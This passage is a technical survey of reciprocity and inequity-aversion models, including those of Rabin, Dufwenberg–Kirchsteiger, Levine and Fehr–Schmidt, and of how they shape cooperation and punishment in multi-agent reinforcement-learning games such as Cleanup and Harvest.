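Rabin's fair amount depends on what the other player could have done. Given player i's own action, let hᵢ be the highest payoff that player j could have given i and lᵢ the lowest. The equitable payoff eᵢ is halfway between them. (If some of j's options are inefficient, meaning that another option would be better for one player and no worse for either, Rabin leaves those out when finding the lower end of the midpoint.) Player j's kindness to i is

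fⱼ = (xᵢ − eᵢ)/(hᵢ − lᵢ),

where xᵢ is the payoff that j intends i to have. Kindness ranges from −1 to 1/2, and is zero if j had no influence on i's payoff. Player i then maximises

xᵢ + fⱼ(1 + fᵢ),

where fᵢ is i's own kindness to j. If j is kind, i gains by being kind in return, and if j is unkind, i gains by being unkind.

Each point that i gives to j raises fᵢ by 1/(hⱼ − lⱼ), so it is worth fⱼ/(hⱼ − lⱼ) to i. This value is the weight w.

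*Some Thoughts on Rabin Fairness* (Baumann and Baumann, 2025) applies the model to the same payoffs as the running example. If the agent cooperates, its partner can give it 3 or 0, so the equitable payoff is 1.5. The partner's kindness is then (3 − 1.5)/3 = 1/2 if it cooperates and −1/2 if it defects. If the agent defects, the partner can give it 5 or 1, so the equitable payoff is 3, but the kindness values are the same. The agent controls 3 points of a cooperator's payoff and 4 points of a defector's. Dividing the partner's kindness by these amounts gives a weight of 1/6 towards a cooperator and −1/8 towards a defector.

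In a fairness equilibrium, each player does the best it can by the combined measure and is right about what the other is doing and expects. Mutual cooperation is not a fairness equilibrium at these payoffs, because the weight of 1/6 is well short of 2/3. In Rabin's model, however, the result depends on the size of the stakes. If we multiply all the payoffs by X, the kindness values stay the same but each point changes them less, so the weights become 1/(6X) and −1/(8X). The first reaches 2/3 when X is 1/4, which agrees with Baumann and Baumann's finding that mutual cooperation is a fairness equilibrium when X is at most 1/4. Mutual defection is a fairness equilibrium at any scale. An outcome in which one player exploits the other never is, because the exploited player would always rather defect.

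Rabin deliberately made his model sensitive to the size of the stakes. In an ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum, and the other either accepts the split or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. Rabin expected most people to reject an offer of 10 cents out of a dollar, but the vast majority to accept $1 million out of $10 million.

The equitable payoff serves as the status quo here. Unusually for a status quo, it depends only on the options open to the other player, not on history. Rabin acknowledged this omission, since people's ideas of fairness depend heavily on reference points such as a shop's past prices.

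### Moves in sequence

Rabin's players choose their whole strategies at once, which causes a problem when player 2 sees player 1's move before responding. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger (2004), in *A theory of sequential reciprocity*, point out that Rabin's model allows an equilibrium in which player 2 would cooperate even after a defection. Because player 1 cooperates in this equilibrium, player 2 never has to carry out that part of its strategy and loses nothing by including it. People in experiments almost never cooperate after a defection.

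In Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's model, players revise their view of each other's kindness after every move and must respond optimally at every point in the game. Kindness is the payoff a player intends to give minus the equitable payoff, and it is not divided by the range as in Rabin's model. The weight is a sensitivity parameter Y times the other player's kindness. This is the rule w = −kLᵢ again, with Y as k and the equitable payoff as the baseline.

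In the running example, suppose player 2 copies player 1's move. Player 1 then gives player 2 a payoff of 3 by cooperating or 1 by defecting. The equitable payoff is 2, so cooperating has a kindness of 1 and player 2's weight is Y. Player 2 will return the cooperation, as supposed, if Y is at least 2/3. After a defection, the kindness is −1, the weight is −Y, and player 2 always defects.

If Y is below 1/3, player 2 exploits a cooperator. Between 1/3 and 2/3, player 2's response depends on what player 1 expects, because cooperating is less generous the more player 1 expects to be repaid. If player 1 expects exploitation, cooperating gives player 2 a payoff of 5, which is a kindness of 2 and deserves repayment. If player 1 expects repayment, cooperating is a kindness of only 1, which is too little to deserve it. In equilibrium, player 2 repays with probability 2 − 2/(3Y), which is two thirds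 of the time when Y is 0.5.

Leaving out the division by the range also reverses the effect of the stakes. If we multiply all payoffs by 10, Rabin's weights shrink to a tenth, but Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's grow tenfold, because a gift of 10 counts as ten times as kind as a gift of 1. Under their formula, unless Y is smaller in larger games, people would be more willing to reject a tenth of $10 million than a tenth of a dollar. A designer who uses either formula has to decide whether an agent should become more or less vindictive as the stakes rise.

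*Sequential reciprocity in two-player, two-stage games* tested the theory by recording players' moves and asking about their beliefs. About 80% of first movers made the choice that best served their material interests, the choice the theory predicts, or one that did both. Since that figure includes selfish choices, it is weak evidence for reciprocity. The other first movers were almost always kinder than the theory predicts. In *Modelling Kindness*, Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger (2018) later defended their definition of kindness against Rabin's, but revised it slightly to fix a flaw that Isoni and Sugden had found.

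Chuan and Zhang (2025) also extend the idea to people who had no part in the original exchange. Their paper, *Pay It Forward*, combines altruism, inequity aversion and indirect reciprocity in one model. In their experiment, altruism and indirect reciprocity led people to pass a stranger's kindness on to someone else. A fairness function that included indirect reciprocity would let one partner's conduct change the weight on another's losses.

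### Character and misconduct

Levine objected that theories like Rabin's need a standard of fairness, and that no obvious standard fits every game. In Levine's own model, players care whether their opponents are nice people. Each player has a fixed coefficient a between −1 and 1, negative for the spiteful and positive for the altruistic, and the weight that player i puts on player j's payoff is

w = (aᵢ + λaⱼ)/(1 + λ),

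where λ is between 0 and 1. If λ is 0, the player's own character determines the weight. If it is higher, the player is better disposed towards altruists than towards the spiteful. Players can't see each other's coefficients, but they can draw conclusions from each other's actions.

Levine estimated the parameters from ultimatum games over $10. About a third of players rejected demands of around $7, giving up $3 to deny the proposer $7, which requires a weight below −3/7. If λ were 0, many ordinary players would have to be this spiteful towards everyone, and they would then make greedy demands themselves, but most players asked for about $6 or less. A λ of 0.45 fits both the rejections and the modest demands. A demand of $7 shows that the proposer is spiteful, with a coefficient of −0.9. A mildly spiteful responder, with a coefficient of −0.22, then has a weight of about −0.43, which is almost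 exactly −3/7.

The estimate for altruists came from a different game, in which players took turns either taking most of a growing pot or passing. At the last move, 18% of players gave up $1.60 to give the other player an extra $5.60. Anyone just willing to do this has a weight of 1.60/5.60, or about 0.29. Levine's final population was 28% altruistic, 52% mildly spiteful and 20% very spiteful. These figures also predicted the earlier moves in the game well. Players' choices fell short of the model's optimum by an average of 1.5 cents per game, compared with 14.5 cents for a model of selfish players.

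The highest weight in this population is 0.29, which an altruist has when certain of facing another altruist. In the running example, nobody in the population would cooperate with a partner they expected to cooperate, because providing 3 would not be worth giving up 2. People with these weights are ready to punish, but they help only when helping requires little sacrifice. An engineer who wanted mutual cooperation would have to choose higher weights.

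In *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests*, Charness and Rabin (2002) model players who start with goodwill and withdraw it after misconduct. Each player maximises a weighted average of the two payoffs. The share on the other player's payoff is ρ when the player is ahead and σ when it is behind, and it drops by θ if the other player has misbehaved. A share p corresponds to a weight w of p/(1 − p), so the thresholds of 2/3 and 1/4 become shares of 0.4 and 0.2.

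In the running example, a player cooperates with a cooperator if ρ is at least 0.4, and with a defector if σ − θ is at least 0.2. With ρ and σ both at 0.45 and θ at 0.3, the player is generous by default but doesn't cooperate with defectors. With ρ at 0.45 and σ at 0.1, it doesn't cooperate with defectors even if θ is zero, because doing so would leave it with the lower payoff. A player can therefore treat cooperators and defectors differently based only on the distribution of payoffs, without a record of their conduct. The Fehr–Schmidt model of inequity aversion uses the same principle.

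The experiments behind the model included 29 games and 467 participants. In one choice, where no one had misbehaved, players could take 400 each or a split of 375 for themselves and 750 for the other player. About half chose the second, giving up 25 so that the other player gained 350. None of 36 players chose to destroy an 800–200 split that left them with the smaller share. Earlier helpful behaviour did little to make players more generous, but selfish behaviour made them less willing to sacrifice for the person responsible, and sometimes willing to pay to hurt them. Charness and Rabin call this reduced willingness to sacrifice "concern withdrawal". They also say Rabin's earlier explanation of helpful sacrifice as a response to kindness was misleading, since people sacrifice about as readily when nobody has been kind to them.

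This suggests a default weight above zero that falls after a defection. Under Rabin's original formula, a partner who has been neither kind nor unkind has a weight of zero, so someone has to make the first kind move. However, the simple version of Charness and Rabin's model does not define misbehaviour, so it still needs a definition of defection.

### Choice and accident

Suppose an agent cooperates and receives 0, which is 3 less than it would have received from mutual cooperation. Its partner may have chosen to defect, or may have tried to cooperate and defected by mistake. A rule like w = −kLᵢ, applied to the payoff the agent received, gives the same weight in both cases.

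Rabin's kindness depends on what the partner meant to do. After a defection, kindness is −1/2 if the partner chose to defect and 1/2 if it tried to cooperate and slipped, so an agent that knew about the slip would want to repay the attempted cooperation. Usually the agent has to estimate the partner's intention. If 80% of partners try to cooperate and one move in twenty is reversed by accident, then 4% of all moves are accidental defections and 19% are deliberate. The chance that a defection was an accident is 4/23, or about 17%, and the partner's expected kindness is about −0.33 instead of −0.5.

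Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger exclude this possibility by assumption. Their games have no chance events, and a player who sees a defection concludes that it was deliberate. They need this assumption to guarantee that player 2 will want to retaliate even if player 2 had been certain that player 1 would cooperate. An agent that made the same assumption in a noisy environment would punish accidental defections as if they were deliberate.

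In Levine's model, an accidental loss matters only as misleading evidence about a partner's character, so a long record of good behaviour keeps the partner from being judged badly for it. In *A theory of reciprocity*, Falk and Fischbacher draw on a questionnaire about how people judge kindness and count both the intention and the outcome. An agent using their model could react to an accidental loss, though less strongly than to a deliberate one.

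Judging kindness by intentions also means that compulsory cooperation doesn't count as kind. Rabin considers a version of the dilemma in which player 2 can only cooperate. Player 1 still receives 3 by cooperating, but player 2's kindness is zero because it had no choice. The weight is therefore zero, and player 1 defects. In an earlier version of their paper, *A Theory of Sequential Reciprocity* (1998), Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger likewise treat a player with only one option as neither kind nor unkind. This could be a problem among artificial agents, because they would defect against a partner whose designers had made it incapable of defecting.

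### Fixed dispositions

Some people hurt others who have done nothing wrong. In experiments where players contribute to a common fund and can then pay to punish each other, some contributors punish other contributors. Reciprocity can't explain this, so Baumann and Baumann developed the sadism-egoism-altruism model, in which the weight is a personality trait. Baumann (2025), in *Analysis of the Sadism-Egoism-Altruism Model and Comparison of it to Related Models*, examines its properties. An agent maximises

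(1 − |d|)xᵢ + dxⱼ,

where its disposition d runs from −1 for a pure sadist through 0 for an egoist to 1 for a pure altruist. (Baumann writes λ for d.) Dividing by 1 − |d| gives w = d/(1 − |d|). In the punishment game that Baumann describes, it costs 1 to make the other player lose 10, so any disposition below −1/11 is sadistic enough. The model can account for one cooperator punishing another, but not for both punishing each other.

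Baumann calculates the equilibria of the running example for every pair of dispositions. The boundaries are at d = 0.4 and d = 0.2, which correspond to the weights of 2/3 and 1/4. If both players are above 0.4, both cooperate, and if both are below 0.2, both defect. If both are in between, one player exploits the other in every pure-strategy equilibrium. The exploited player could raise its payoff from 0 to 1 by defecting, but it cares enough about the exploiter's payoff of 5 to keep cooperating.

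Baumann also proves that for every fairness equilibrium in pure strategies, some fixed dispositions make the same outcome an equilibrium. This is because an equilibrium fixes how kind each player believes the other to be, which reduces Rabin's formula to a player's own payoff plus a fixed multiple of the other's. At the scale of X = 1/4, a Rabin player in mutual cooperation has a weight of 2/3 and behaves like someone with a disposition of 0.4. In mutual defection, the same player has a weight of −1/2 and behaves like a sadist with a disposition of −1/3. An observer who saw only one of these outcomes could not tell a reciprocator from a player with a fixed disposition, but could do so after seeing the same player with both a cooperating and a defecting partner.

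The converse does not hold. In a two-player game with two actions each, every possible outcome, including exploitation, has some pair of dispositions that supports it, whereas Rabin's model excludes exploitation at any scale. A model that allows every outcome predicts little until someone has measured the dispositions, so Baumann treats the range of dispositions that supports an outcome as the informative part.

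### Self-confirming hostility

When weights respond to conduct, mutual suspicion can become stable. With small stakes, both mutual cooperation and mutual defection are fairness equilibria in the running example, and Baumann and Baumann note that the theory can't be used to predict which one two strangers will reach. Rabin proved more generally that, if kindness varies continuously with the players' strategies, every game has an equilibrium in which neither player is kind, but some games have none in which both are. This asymmetry arises because kindness is defined so that being kind always means giving up some material payoff. A player can therefore have a selfish reason to be unkind to a kind partner, but never to be kind to an unkind one.

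Hostility can persist even when a player would gain materially by ending it. In the sequential version of the running example, suppose player 1 knows that player 2 would return cooperation for cooperation. Player 1 would get 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Suppose player 1 also believes that player 2 expects a defection and intends to answer it with another. Player 2 could give a defector 5 but intends to give it 1, which is 2 below the equitable payoff of 3, so player 1's weight on player 2's payoff is −2Y. Cooperating instead of defecting would raise both payoffs by 2, which player 1 values at 2 − 4Y. If its Y is above 1/2, player 1 prefers to defect, which confirms player 2's expectation. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger found the same self-fulfilling expectations in their version of the game.

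These equilibria depend on beliefs about beliefs, which an agent can't read off its partner's actions. Rabin's example is a couple who want to go out together, though player 1 prefers opera and player 2 prefers boxing. Suppose player 2 goes to the boxing. If player 2 expected to meet player 1 there, the choice was friendly enough. If player 2 expected player 1 to be at the opera, player 2 gave up a shared evening out of spite, and player 1 may go to the opera alone in return. Player 2's action is the same in both cases, so payoffs that depend only on actions can't represent both reactions. A learning agent with this kind of fairness function would need to estimate what its partner expected of it, and an error in that estimate could lead the two to keep punishing each other.

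An agent can avoid the problem by responding to actions alone, as tit-for-tat does, but then it cannot excuse accidents. Levine's model is a partial compromise. It needs beliefs about the partner's character, but these are ordinary beliefs about a hidden fact, which evidence can correct.

Rabin's definition of kindness also handles mutually beneficial cooperation poorly. In one of Rabin's examples, a partner leaving a business can divide the profits now or leave the money in and trust the other to share a larger sum later. The model predicts that the other will keep everything, because trusting someone only in the hope of a larger payoff doesn't count as kind. Rabin found this implausible and suggested that future models might reward trust directly. The problem is more serious in a repeated game, because cooperating is in each player's own interest if the players are patient enough, and by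 Rabin's standard neither then owes the other anything for it. A fairness function for repeated play therefore has to give some credit for cooperation that also benefits the cooperator.

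## Inequity aversion: responding to unequal payoffs

An inequity-averse agent compares its own payoff with its partner's and dislikes any difference, whatever its cause, so it does not need to judge its partner's motives. It gives full credit to cooperation that also benefits the cooperator, because such cooperation leaves both players with equal payoffs.

The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published the standard model in 1999. With two players, player i's utility is

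Uᵢ = xᵢ − α max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − β max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0).

The α term measures the player's aversion to disadvantageous inequity and applies when its payoff is lower than the other player's, while the β term measures its aversion to advantageous inequity and applies when its payoff is higher. Researchers often call these aversions envy and guilt, though in an artificial agent they are only parts of a formula. In a larger group, the player compares itself with each of the others and averages the results.

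Fehr and Schmidt assumed that α is at least as large as β, and that β is at least 0 and below 1. A player with a β above 1 would throw away its own money just to reduce its lead. Nunnari and Pozzi (2022) point out in *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* that the same formula describes other preferences when α and β have other signs. For example, a positive α with a negative β describes a spiteful player, who enjoys being ahead.

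A player who is ahead maximises (1 − β)xᵢ + βxⱼ, so its weight on its partner's payoff loss is w = β/(1 − β). A player who is behind maximises (1 + α)xᵢ − αxⱼ, so w = −α/(1 + α). The fairness function therefore takes one of two values, depending on which player is ahead. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.4, the weight is 2/3 when the partner is behind and −1/3 when the partner is ahead. Comparing payoffs is equivalent to comparing payoff losses from a baseline that is the same for both players, although the model has no explicit status quo.

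### Conditional cooperation without memory

In a single round of the running example, an inequity-averse agent has these utilities:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3 | −5α |
| **Agent defects** | 5 − 5β | 1 |

If the partner cooperates, the agent should cooperate when 3 ≥ 5 − 5β, which means β ≥ 0.4. If the partner defects, the agent should defect whatever its level of envy, since 1 > −5α. An agent with enough guilt therefore reciprocates as tit-for-tat does, but it needs no memory because it matches the move it expects from its partner in this round.

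If both players have a β above 0.4, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria of a single round, and expectations decide between them. An agent that expects its partner to cooperate with probability q should cooperate when

q ≥ (1 + 5α)/(5α + 5β − 1).

With β at 0.6, this threshold is 50% for an agent without envy, 78% for an agent with an α of 0.5, and 95% for one with an α of 4. Envy makes an agent less willing to cooperate because it increases its loss from being exploited.

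A partner can exploit this lack of memory. Suppose it defects at random in one round out of five. An agent with an α of 0.5 and a β of 0.6 that considers one round at a time will keep cooperating, because the partner's 80% cooperation rate is above the agent's threshold. The partner then averages a payoff of 3.4 per round and the agent 2.4.

In the repeated game, guilt helps even when it is too weak to secure cooperation in a single round. If both players follow grim trigger, a player who defects now receives a utility of 5 − 5β, followed by 1 in every later round. Cooperating is at least as good when

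3 ≥ (5 − 5β)(1 − γ) + γ,

which gives

γ ≥ (2 − 5β)/(4 − 5β).

Without guilt (β = 0), the threshold is the usual 0.5. It falls to 1/3 at β = 0.2 and reaches zero at β = 0.4, because the player would then cooperate even in a single round.

Envy has no effect on this threshold, since permanent mutual defection gives both players the same payoff. But it can rule out the unequal equilibrium in which one player always cooperates and the other defects every third round. The exploited player's utilities are 3, 3 and −5α in each cycle, an average of 2 − 5α/3 per round. If α is above 0.6, this average is less than the 1 it would get from mutual defection, and the player will refuse the arrangement however patient it is.

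### Evidence from the laboratory

Nunnari and Pozzi combined 289 estimates of the two parameters from 40 articles. The pooled average was 0.467 for α, with a 95% probability that the true value lies between 0.302 and 0.642. For β it was 0.331, with a 95% interval of 0.266 to 0.396. A player with the average β would defect in a single round of the running example, but would keep cooperating under grim trigger if γ were at least 0.15.

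The estimates vary widely and often conflict with some of Fehr and Schmidt's assumptions. About 40% of the estimates of α were zero or negative. Among studies that estimated both parameters, α exceeded β only about 40% of the time, and the two were uncorrelated.

Most people have some kind of social preference, according to a review by Fehr and Charness (2025), *Social Preferences*. Recent experiments support inequity aversion in particular. Stringhi (2026), in *Guilt and Fairness*, studied a game in which a first player can trust a second, who can then share the proceeds. When the first player's starting money was doubled, the proportion of second players who shared fell from 44.1% to 20.3%, which fits the idea that people dislike giving to someone who is already better off.

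There is evidence against the model's assumption that responders ignore how an inequality came about. If a responder in an ultimatum game is offered 2 out of 10, accepting has a utility of 2 − 6α and rejecting has a utility of 0. The responder should therefore reject if α is above 1/3, whatever else the proposer could have offered. Fehr and Schmidt's original calibration gave 30% of people an α of 0, 30% an α of 0.5, 30% an α of 1 and 10% an α of 4, so 70% should reject. But in the experiment that König analysed, no more than 44% did, and the figure depended on what else the proposer could have offered.

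None of Charness and Rabin's players chose to destroy an 800–200 split. It has the same proportions as the 8–2 offer, so the model predicts that anyone with an α above 1/3 would have destroyed it. Much of what looks like envy in ultimatum games is probably resentment of the proposer's choice. This would also explain why Nunnari and Pozzi found higher estimates of α in strategic games than in tasks where one person chose between distributions.

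### Smoothed rewards in Markov games

Fehr and Schmidt's formula compares payoffs that arrive together. In a Markov game, one agent may be rewarded now and another fifty steps later, so a comparison at any single moment means little. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, solved this by giving each agent a running total of its rewards that gradually fades:

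eⱼ(t) = γλeⱼ(t − 1) + rⱼ(t).

Here rⱼ(t) is agent j's reward at step t, γ is the discount factor and λ is a further setting that controls the rate of fading. With N agents, agent i learns from the adjusted reward

uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) × Σⱼ max(eⱼ − eᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σⱼ max(eᵢ − eⱼ, 0).

The fading total, or trace, gives the agent a short memory, which changes its response to a defection. Suppose γλ is 0.89, and an agent with an α of 0.5 and a β of 0.6 was level with its partner until the partner exploited it. The partner's lead of 5 fades to 4.45 in the next round. If both now cooperate, the agent's adjusted reward is 3 − 0.5 × 4.45, or about 0.8. If the agent defects while its partner cooperates, it moves ahead by 0.55 and its adjusted reward is 5 − 0.6 × 0.55, or about 4.7, so it retaliates. In the following round, the β penalty for being ahead makes cooperation the better choice again,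 because exploiting the partner a second time would put the agent far ahead.

With the trace, the agent retaliates once and then resumes cooperating, whereas it would have let the defection pass if it compared only single rounds. If it gets no chance to retaliate, the partner's lead halves about every six rounds. By the fifteenth round, the lead is too small to justify retaliation, so the agent forgives the defection.

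The trace also changes what the parameters mean, because each reward affects the comparison at every later step until its trace fades. Hughes and colleagues got their best results with an α of 5 and a β of 0.05, but these values can't be compared with the laboratory estimates.

### Cleanup and Harvest

Hughes and colleagues tested groups of five agents in two games on a grid. Each apple an agent eats adds 1 to its reward in both games. An agent can also fire a beam that takes 50 from another agent's reward and 1 from its own.

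In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody removes waste from the water supply, which is some distance from the apple field. Cleaning brings no reward, so each agent would rather eat while the others clean. In Harvest, apples grow back faster near other apples, and a patch that the agents strip bare never recovers. Each agent would rather eat quickly while the others hold back. Selfish agents did badly in both games.

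In Cleanup, when all five agents in a group had guilt, two of them consistently cleaned large amounts of waste and the group's total reward rose substantially. An agent that is ahead can quickly learn that cleaning lets the others eat and so reduces its lead. Envy did not help, because fining a free rider does not make cleaning more attractive.

In Harvest the results were reversed. Guilt helped only slightly, because the comparison between agents changed constantly with the arrangement of the apples and was little use for deciding when to hold back. Envy helped much more, because an agent that takes too many apples moves ahead, which gives an envious agent an immediate reason to fine it. One envious agent among five was enough to make the harvest sustainable.

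Learning algorithms are poor at connecting an act to damage that appears long afterward, as it does with overharvesting or neglecting the water supply. Inequity arises almost at once, so guilt and envy penalties can follow soon after the act. When Hughes and colleagues delayed these penalties, the benefits disappeared.

Neither solution was satisfactory. In Harvest, the group lost so much reward to fines that it gained far less than the number of apples eaten would suggest. The guilty agents in Cleanup didn't need fines, but they were easy to exploit, and cooperation depended on a large share of the group being prone to guilt. A designer who controls only one agent could make it envious and hope to police a game like Harvest, but could not expect one guilty agent to make the group cooperate in a game like Cleanup.

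### Investments that look like losses

A trace records only what an agent has already earned, so it understates how well an agent is doing if its work will pay off later. An agent that has just eaten an apple appears to be far ahead of one that has been cleaning, even if the cleaner is about to eat the apples its work produced. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) gave agents like those of Hughes and colleagues a strong aversion to being ahead, and found that this error made the agents stop eating altogether.

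With a weaker aversion, groups of five in a version of Cleanup earned an average of 964 per episode, compared with 248 for selfish agents. Mohamed and colleagues then added a look-ahead, which credits each agent with its estimated future earnings. They also stopped showing agents one another's rewards, so each agent learned to predict its own rewards and used the predictions to judge how well the others were doing. Groups of these agents earned 1,353, and their poorest member earned 252 instead of 96. However, when agents could see only the area around them, the look-ahead produced false gaps between them and cooperation collapsed.

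The same researchers also cast doubt on the success of envy in Harvest. They trained groups of seven on a similar game with the same fines. Selfish agents earned a total of 211, while inequity-averse agents averaged −1,935. Only fines can push the total below zero, so agents in some groups must have fined one another heavily. The average is very uncertain (95% interval about ±4,600), but it suggests that envious policing can turn into mutual retaliation. A fine of 50 leaves its target with much less than the others, which gives an envious target a reason to retaliate.

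Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, also replaced past rewards with expected future ones, and they combined fairness with altruism. Their agents maximise

u = (s xᵢ^ρ + (1 − s) xⱼ^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where s is the share of concern that an agent gives to itself. When ρ is 1, u is a weighted average of the two payoffs. As ρ falls, the lower payoff matters more, and in the limit it is all that matters. (The researchers handle negative rewards separately, by applying the same formula to their size and subtracting the result.)

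The table shows this utility for one round of the running example, with s = 0.3. Wei and colleagues used this value in their main experiments, with ρ = 0.2 in Cleanup and ρ = 0.6 in Harvest.

| ρ | Both cooperate | Agent defects on a cooperator | Agent cooperates with a defector | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 3 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 1 |
| **0.6** | 3 | 0.67 | 2.76 | 1 |
| **0.2** | 3 | 0.01 | 0.84 | 1 |

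With a ρ of 1 or 0.6, the agent cooperates even with a defector. At 0.2, it defects against a defector by a narrow margin. Fairness can therefore make an unconditional altruist cooperate conditionally.

In a two-agent Cleanup game where the cleaning tool failed half the time, both of the new agents learned to clean in nine of ten runs. Agents with the older form of inequity aversion did so in two of ten, and their groups earned less than half as much. The new agents also did best in Harvest, though that comparison used only one random seed.

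These agents tended not to punish free riders, which Wei and colleagues list as a limitation. This is because an increase in the partner's payoff never lowers u in the formula, so the agent's weight on its partner's loss is never negative. The agent can withhold cooperation, but it has no reason to give up some of its own payoff to punish its partner. Fehr and Schmidt's envy term would give it a reason, but could also lead to feuds.

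### When equal payoffs are not fair

All these models treat a gap in payoffs as a sign of a problem, which makes sense only if the players have similar prospects. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın et al., 2026) gives an example based on the original story of the two prisoners. The second prisoner has a previous conviction, which adds five years to any sentence. The payoffs are years in prison, written as negative numbers.

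| | Second prisoner cooperates | Second prisoner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First prisoner cooperates** | −1, −6 | −3, −5 |
| **First prisoner defects** | 0, −8 | −2, −7 |

Both prisoners face an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, but the second serves a longer sentence than the first in every outcome. Even when the second prisoner exploits the first, the second serves five years and the first serves three.

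Fehr and Schmidt's formula gives bad results here because it can make the first prisoner cooperate unconditionally, while giving the second an extra reason to exploit it. The first prisoner is always ahead, so envy never applies to it. If its β is at least 1/3, it always cooperates, because cooperating reduces its lead by three years whatever the other does. The second prisoner always defects, because defecting shortens its own sentence and also reduces the gap by three years.

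In this example, it would be enough to compare each prisoner's loss relative to its payoff from mutual cooperation, instead of comparing raw payoffs. Subtracting these baselines, −1 for the first prisoner and −6 for the second, would cancel out the five extra years. Each prisoner would then cooperate with a cooperator if its β were at least 1/3, and defect against a defector. Subtraction alone would not work if one player's payoffs were also on a larger scale.

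Demir and colleagues propose a correction that handles both problems, along with two others:

- Each agent's trace is rescaled to run from 0, the lowest value it has had so far, to 1, the highest. Agents then compare how well each is doing within its own range.
- A multiplier strengthens the social preferences of agents whose actions have more effect on the others. The designers set it by hand.
- Agents learn the scores of those they can see, and pass on what they know about the rest. They no longer need constant access to everyone's rewards.

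The researchers tested these three corrections in a version of Harvest with ten agents, where an apple was worth 0.5 to half of them and 1.5 to the others. Agents could use a beam to remove one another from the game for 25 steps. Under ordinary inequity aversion, the low-reward agents received such heavy penalties for being behind that they stopped moving, and the high-reward agents took the remaining apples. A related method, social value orientation, which aims for a set ratio between an agent's reward and the others' average, led low-reward agents to target high-reward ones with the beam because this narrowed the gap in rewards. With the corrections, both types of agent cooperated and the targeting stopped.

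The corrected methods also did better in a coin-collecting game, and when the agents differed in what their actions could do rather than in their rewards. But rescaling can make an agent that others have always exploited look prosperous, because its maximum is so low that a small reward can put it near the top of its range. The multiplier also increases envy along with guilt, so an agent that the designers hold to a higher standard becomes more willing to punish. False reports can mislead agents that rely on reported scores, as they can with any equal-share baseline.

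### Fairness between groups

Some fair learning algorithms reduce inequality without being a response to anyone's conduct. Fair-PPO, which La Malfa, Zhang and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Fairness Aware Reinforcement Learning via Proximal Policy Optimization*, is one example. It modifies proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient method, by adding a penalty for unequal results between two groups. One group has a characteristic, such as a disability, that ought not to affect its rewards. In the simplest version, the penalty is proportional to

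a|G₁ − G₀| + b|V₁ − V₀|,

where G₁ and G₀ are the groups' average total rewards in the last episode, V₁ and V₀ are their average predicted future rewards, and a and b set the balance between past and future.

If each group had only one member, the past term would resemble Fehr and Schmidt's formula with equal weights on envy and guilt. But the past term compares totals for a whole episode. In the running example, two players who took turns exploiting each other would incur no penalty, and neither would two who always defected. The penalty also doesn't depend on which group caused a disparity.

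In one experiment, agents managed a simulated hospital where some patients had impaired mobility. The fairest setting in the main comparison reduced the disparity between impaired and other patients from 6.83 to 5.31, but the number of patients treated each day fell from 106 to 69. A milder setting cut the disparity to 6.62 with almost no drop in the number treated. Two rival algorithms treated more than 220 patients a day, with disparities of 9.10 and 11.76.

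The patients in this simulation were not learning agents and did nothing that called for a response. That suits an aim like equal treatment of disabled patients, which nobody should have to earn by cooperating. But the simulation leaves out the other player's conduct, which matters most when an agent faces a defector.

### Inequity and blame

In the symmetric prisoner's dilemma, an exploiter always ends up with a higher payoff than its victim, so a rule that responds to inequity behaves very much like one that responds to wrongdoing. The two rules behave differently in other situations.

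Suppose two players have been earning 3 each by cooperating, and one of them then reduces both payoffs to 1. Their payoffs are still equal, so inequity aversion gives the victim no reason to retaliate. If the culprit instead blunders and ends up with −1 while the victim gets 0, the victim is ahead. It now puts a positive weight on the culprit's loss and will make sacrifices to help the player who harmed it.

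Envy can also lead agents to punish a player who has done nothing wrong. Hughes and colleagues built a small game in which two agents collected apples in separate rooms, and one room started with twice as many apples as the other. The agent with fewer apples could press a button that removed the other's uncollected apples. Envious agents learned to press it, although they gained nothing by it and the other agent had merely started with more. Envy worked as policing in Harvest only because the agents who got ahead tended to be the ones overharvesting.

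Merit and luck both affect how people judge an unequal distribution, as Fehr and Charness (2024) discuss in an earlier version of *Social Preferences*. An inequity-averse agent, however, treats an accidental defection like a deliberate one, and a lead that its partner earned by hard work like one that its partner stole. The agent's task is easier than under Rabin's model because it never has to estimate intentions, but it cannot assign blame, whatever the values of α and β.

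Some economists have therefore added the other player's conduct to the formula. Nunnari and Pozzi describe one variant with separate terms for kind and unkind behaviour, and another in which the other player's intentions change the strength of envy and guilt. Both can distinguish a proposer who chose an 8–2 split from one who had no alternative.

Guilt can also be limited to harm the agent itself caused. Mehta and Shah (2026), in *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, trained pairs of agents to choose between a safe payment and a lottery that would affect both of them. The choosing agent was penalized only if it chose the lottery and its partner then got less than the lottery's average payout. The researchers based the size of the penalty on a study of 40 people's reported happiness. The trained agents chose the safe payment 45.9% of the time, close to the human figure of 48.4%. However, the estimate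 behind the penalty was too imprecise to distinguish from zero, so the match is weak evidence that human guilt works this way. The design does show that a penalty can depend on who made the choice as well as on who ended up with less. To apply the same idea to a partner's choices, the agent would have to work out how much of its loss the partner had caused.

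## Learning agents that keep an account of harm

Before an agent can hold its partner responsible for a loss, it has to estimate how much of the loss the partner caused. It can read this from the payoff table in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, but in a Markov game the harm from an action may arrive many steps later, mixed with the effects of other events. Several research groups have addressed this by training networks to predict the players' returns and using the predictions to keep a running account of each partner's conduct.

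### Two policies and a running debit

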